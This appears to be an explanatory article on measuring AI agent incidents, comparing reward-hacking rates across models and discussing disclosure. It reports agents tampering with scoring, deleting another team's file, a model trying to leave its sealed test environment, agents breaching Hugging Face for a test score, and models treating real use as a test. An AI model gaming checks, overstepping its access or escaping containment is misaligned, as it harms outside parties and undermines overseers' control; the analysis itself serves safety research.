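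Another collection, Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*, lists 3,607 user reports from sites such as GitHub and Hacker News, but not X. A language model rated the damage as negligible or minor in 79% of them, significant in 17% and severe, meaning irreversible or critical, in 3.4%. Nobody has verified the reports, but they support the observatory's finding that most incidents do little damage. The site also charts the mix of ratings by month, which shows more directly whether the average incident is becoming more harmful.

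### Tens of thousands of incidents at two companies

Gary Marcus's headline about an "incident toll" is based on a much larger figure than any of these. Mills (2026) reported in the Axios article *Top AI companies probing tens of thousands of security incidents* that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were investigating tens of thousands of cases in which AI models had done something outside evaluators would consider problematic. Her unnamed sources said the cases came from both internal testing and real use over recent months.

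The total includes failed attempts. In some of the tests, the companies were trying to make the models misbehave. Most of the cases are not known to have caused harm outside the companies. The exceptions include OpenAI agents that posted 53 images from ChatGPT users online and others that breached an Australian government website.

A count this high may come mostly from the amount of testing. Mills's sources said AI companies conduct hundreds of thousands of test runs or more. If a company carries out 500,000 runs and its models misbehave in 2% of them, it will find 10,000 incidents. If it then quadruples its testing and the rate halves to 1%, the count will still double to 20,000.

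Deliberate attempts to provoke misbehaviour make the count even harder to interpret. A company will find more incidents if it designs harsher tests or improves its monitoring, while one that barely tests its models could report almost none. Without separate figures for tests and real use, outsiders can't tell how many of the tens of thousands of incidents put a customer at risk.

Published lists depend on companies' openness in the same way. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against their users' intentions. METR found 24 of these in public documents, and 21 of the 24 came from Anthropic's reports on its own models. Anthropic's large share probably reflects how much detail it publishes rather than its models' share of all incidents. METR says it can't rule out much more severe incidents that companies missed or didn't disclose.

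### Cheating rates from 0.8% to 62.8%

Dividing the number of incidents by the number of test runs corrects for increases in testing. Mills reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 tried to leave its sealed test environment in 1.5% of runs in one experiment. Anthropic stressed that the test was adversarial and that the model couldn't complete the task without leaving.

The security company Gray Swan runs a broader test, of reward hacking, which measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives the results for 20 models. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes the test's 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five repeats of each variant. Cheating includes tampering with the scoring and reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose. In one scenario, an agent that was supposed to free up storage space deleted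 a large file that another team was still using.

The table combines Gray Swan's page with figures from InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

| Model | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
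| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

Small differences in this table could be chance. If each model had 500 runs, for example, the difference between 0.8% and 1.1% would be only one or two runs. The difference between 0.8% and 62.8% is far too large to be chance, so the choice of model matters on these tasks.

AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, published in July, found no clear relationship across developers between a model's capability and how often it cheats. It suggests that training methods matter as well as ability. But AISI also warns that the consequences of cheating (*s* in the risk equation) could grow even if the rate (*r*) doesn't, because a more capable model may find ways to cheat that do more damage and are harder to detect.

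### Why a test rate doesn't carry over to ordinary use

Opus 5.5 has a rate of 1.5% in Anthropic's experiment and 4.1% in Gray Swan's. The two tests count different behaviour in different situations, and neither measures the model's rate in an office. METR found that an older model, Opus 4.6, tried to cheat in about 80% of its attempts at an early version of a test called MirrorCode, according to MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026).

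Testers choose situations that are likely to reveal a problem. In Anthropic's experiment, the model could only fail or break the rules, whereas most real tasks have an honest solution. If one in 1,000 real tasks put Opus 5.5 in a similar position and it behaved as it did in the test, it would try to break out in about 15 of every million tasks. The true figure could be lower or higher because nobody has measured how often such situations occur.

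Averages over scenarios have a similar weakness. Gray Swan gives each of its 25 scenarios equal weight, but a company may use an agent for only one or two kinds of work. An agent that cheated in 20% of runs in one scenario and never in the other 24 would average 0.8%. If half of a company's runs resembled that scenario, the company could expect cheating in about 10% of all its runs.

Seeing a teammate's cheat accepted can also make an agent more likely to cheat. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) describes 17 experiments with a total of 20,111 agents. Among agents that saw a teammate's cheat had been accepted, 94% cheated as well. When an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34% still cheated. On new problems, 70% of agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had seen no earlier work.

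In networks of 256 agents, Vaid found that 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. If 5% of agents had such a neighbour, the overall rate would be about 4%. If half did, it would be 23%. A company that replaced single agents with large teams could therefore see much more cheating from the same model, and testing agents one at a time wouldn't have predicted it.

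A model may also behave differently when it detects a test. The observatory found cases in which a model, in its written reasoning, treated a real conversation as a test. If models can't reliably tell the two apart, their behaviour in tests may be closer to their normal behaviour than sceptics fear. This doesn't solve the problem of unusual tasks.

Some people see a close link between tests and real use. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) quotes in its headline the view that cheating on small tasks is a warning about important ones. This is a reasonable argument for avoiding Gemini 3.8 Flash for sensitive work, but it supports ranking models better than it supports forecasting the number of incidents.

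Even the ranking of models can change with the test, because a model can be honest about ordinary work and still break the rules in a hacking exercise. OpenAI's models took the top four places in Gray Swan's results. Yet AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) found that GPT-6 Astra, the predecessor of Gray Swan's best performer, carried out forbidden attacks more often than two earlier OpenAI models. The attacks were simulated, and AISI had turned off the filters meant to block such activity.

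### When users switch models

Even if every model's cheating rate stayed the same, the overall rate would change as users moved between models, which is another composition effect. Suppose models cheated as often in ordinary work as in Gray Swan's test, and all agent runs used Claude Fable 5.2. If a tenth of the runs then moved to Grok 4.7, the overall rate would rise from 4.1% to 8.8%.

InternetUA reports that open-weight models from Nvidia, Z.ai and Moonshot were among the worst in the test, and a company might switch to one of them to save money on its simplest and most numerous tasks. Upgrades could instead lower the rate, which would fall from 62.8% to 8.0% for a customer who moved from Gemini 3.8 Flash to Gemini 4 Neon.

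Someone who saw only the total number of incidents couldn't distinguish such moves from a change in the models themselves. The observatory's figures have the same problem because its count for X covers every company's models.

### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, hundreds of agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and machine learning tools. The agents were trying to improve their results on a cybersecurity test, and nobody had authorised an attack on a real company. The Center for AI Safety's *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic* covers the breach and incidents in which Anthropic's models got into other organisations' systems.

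The immediate harm was to the security of a company that had no part in the test. Mills reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called the incident the most severe OpenAI had seen. Unlike a deleted folder or a false progress report, it had a victim outside OpenAI, and the agents coordinated on a large scale to attack someone else's property in pursuit of a test score.

Measured by harm to people, the breach might not be the worst incident. *Scheming in the wild* mentions a lawsuit alleging that conversations with an OpenAI chatbot contributed to a murder-suicide. If the allegation is true, that case did far more harm to people than the breach did. Altman's description makes most sense as a judgement about loss of control, where the concern is what an agent that behaved similarly could do with access to a power grid or a hospital.

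People disagree about whether the breach was a one-off. Mills reports that some people at OpenAI think it was, because the test was unusual and involved an unreleased model, and the company has since improved its controls. They expect later disclosures to be less severe. Security researchers told her that simple fixes would prevent some of what made the episode look dangerous. Other executives and safety researchers doubted that companies could prevent all such behaviour, because that would require anticipating every route a very persistent model might try.

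Newport, in *Has AI Gone Rogue?*, argues that the July attack wasn't an isolated incident. Anthropic disclosed that its system had gained unauthorised access to three organisations, Meta disclosed a similar incident, and an OpenAI employee said worrying incidents had preceded the July attack. IST's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026) rated three incidents involving OpenAI and Anthropic models at the same level on its loss-of-control scale.

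These cases are strong evidence that the behaviour is not unique to one model or one company. AISI also found the tendency in simulations of a later model, GPT-6 Astra. This evidence is compatible with the narrower claim that damage on the scale of July's is unlikely to recur, because better controls could stop a model from reaching anyone outside even if it keeps trying forbidden things.

Further testing could support or undermine that claim. If OpenAI completed 100,000 comparable runs under its new controls without another breach, the rule of three would put the rate below 3 in 100,000 with 95% confidence. A rate near that limit would still mean about 15 breaches a year at 500,000 runs a year. In September, OpenAI paused training of its most capable models until it had additional safeguards, which suggests its leaders weren't relying on the breach being a one-off.

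### What companies would need to publish

Companies have begun to disclose more. Wheatley reported in September 2026 that OpenAI had introduced a system for reporting such behaviour and had disclosed six more incidents (*OpenAI unveils new framework for reporting 'AI misalignment'*). The observatory wants companies to monitor and disclose serious incidents. According to The News International, the observatory also wants governments to have emergency powers to restrict AI services temporarily. Disclosing incidents helps people learn what went wrong, but it will raise the public count whether or not agents are misbehaving more often.

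To show whether the rate is rising, each company would have to publish its agent runs, incidents and severity together. This invented example covers one company's customers over two quarters:

| | First quarter | Second quarter | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent runs | 100 million | 300 million | 3-fold |
| Incidents | 20,000 | 45,000 | 2.25-fold |
| Incidents per million runs | 200 | 150 | −25% |
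| Serious incidents | 400 | 1,500 | 3.75-fold |
| Serious incidents per million runs | 4 | 5 | +25% |

Incidents have more than doubled, even though each run is less likely to cause one. But each run is now more likely to cause a serious incident, and a regulator would probably care most about that.

Companies would need to report tests separately from real use and give results for each model, so that changes in testing or in which models customers choose didn't look like changes in behaviour. They would also need a shared definition of a serious incident, preferably one that rated damage and deception separately. Because runs differ so much in length, it would also help to report how many hours the agents worked.

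Detection is the hardest part to keep constant. AISI treats its cheating figures as minimums because its automated monitor may miss some cases. A company that improved its monitor could apply the new version to a stored sample of older runs, and outside reviewers could check a random sample from each quarter by hand.

Even complete figures from every company would leave out agents that people run on their own computers with open-weight models, because no developer can count those runs or the incidents in them. Researchers will still need reports from users of these agents and surveys of how many people run them and how often.
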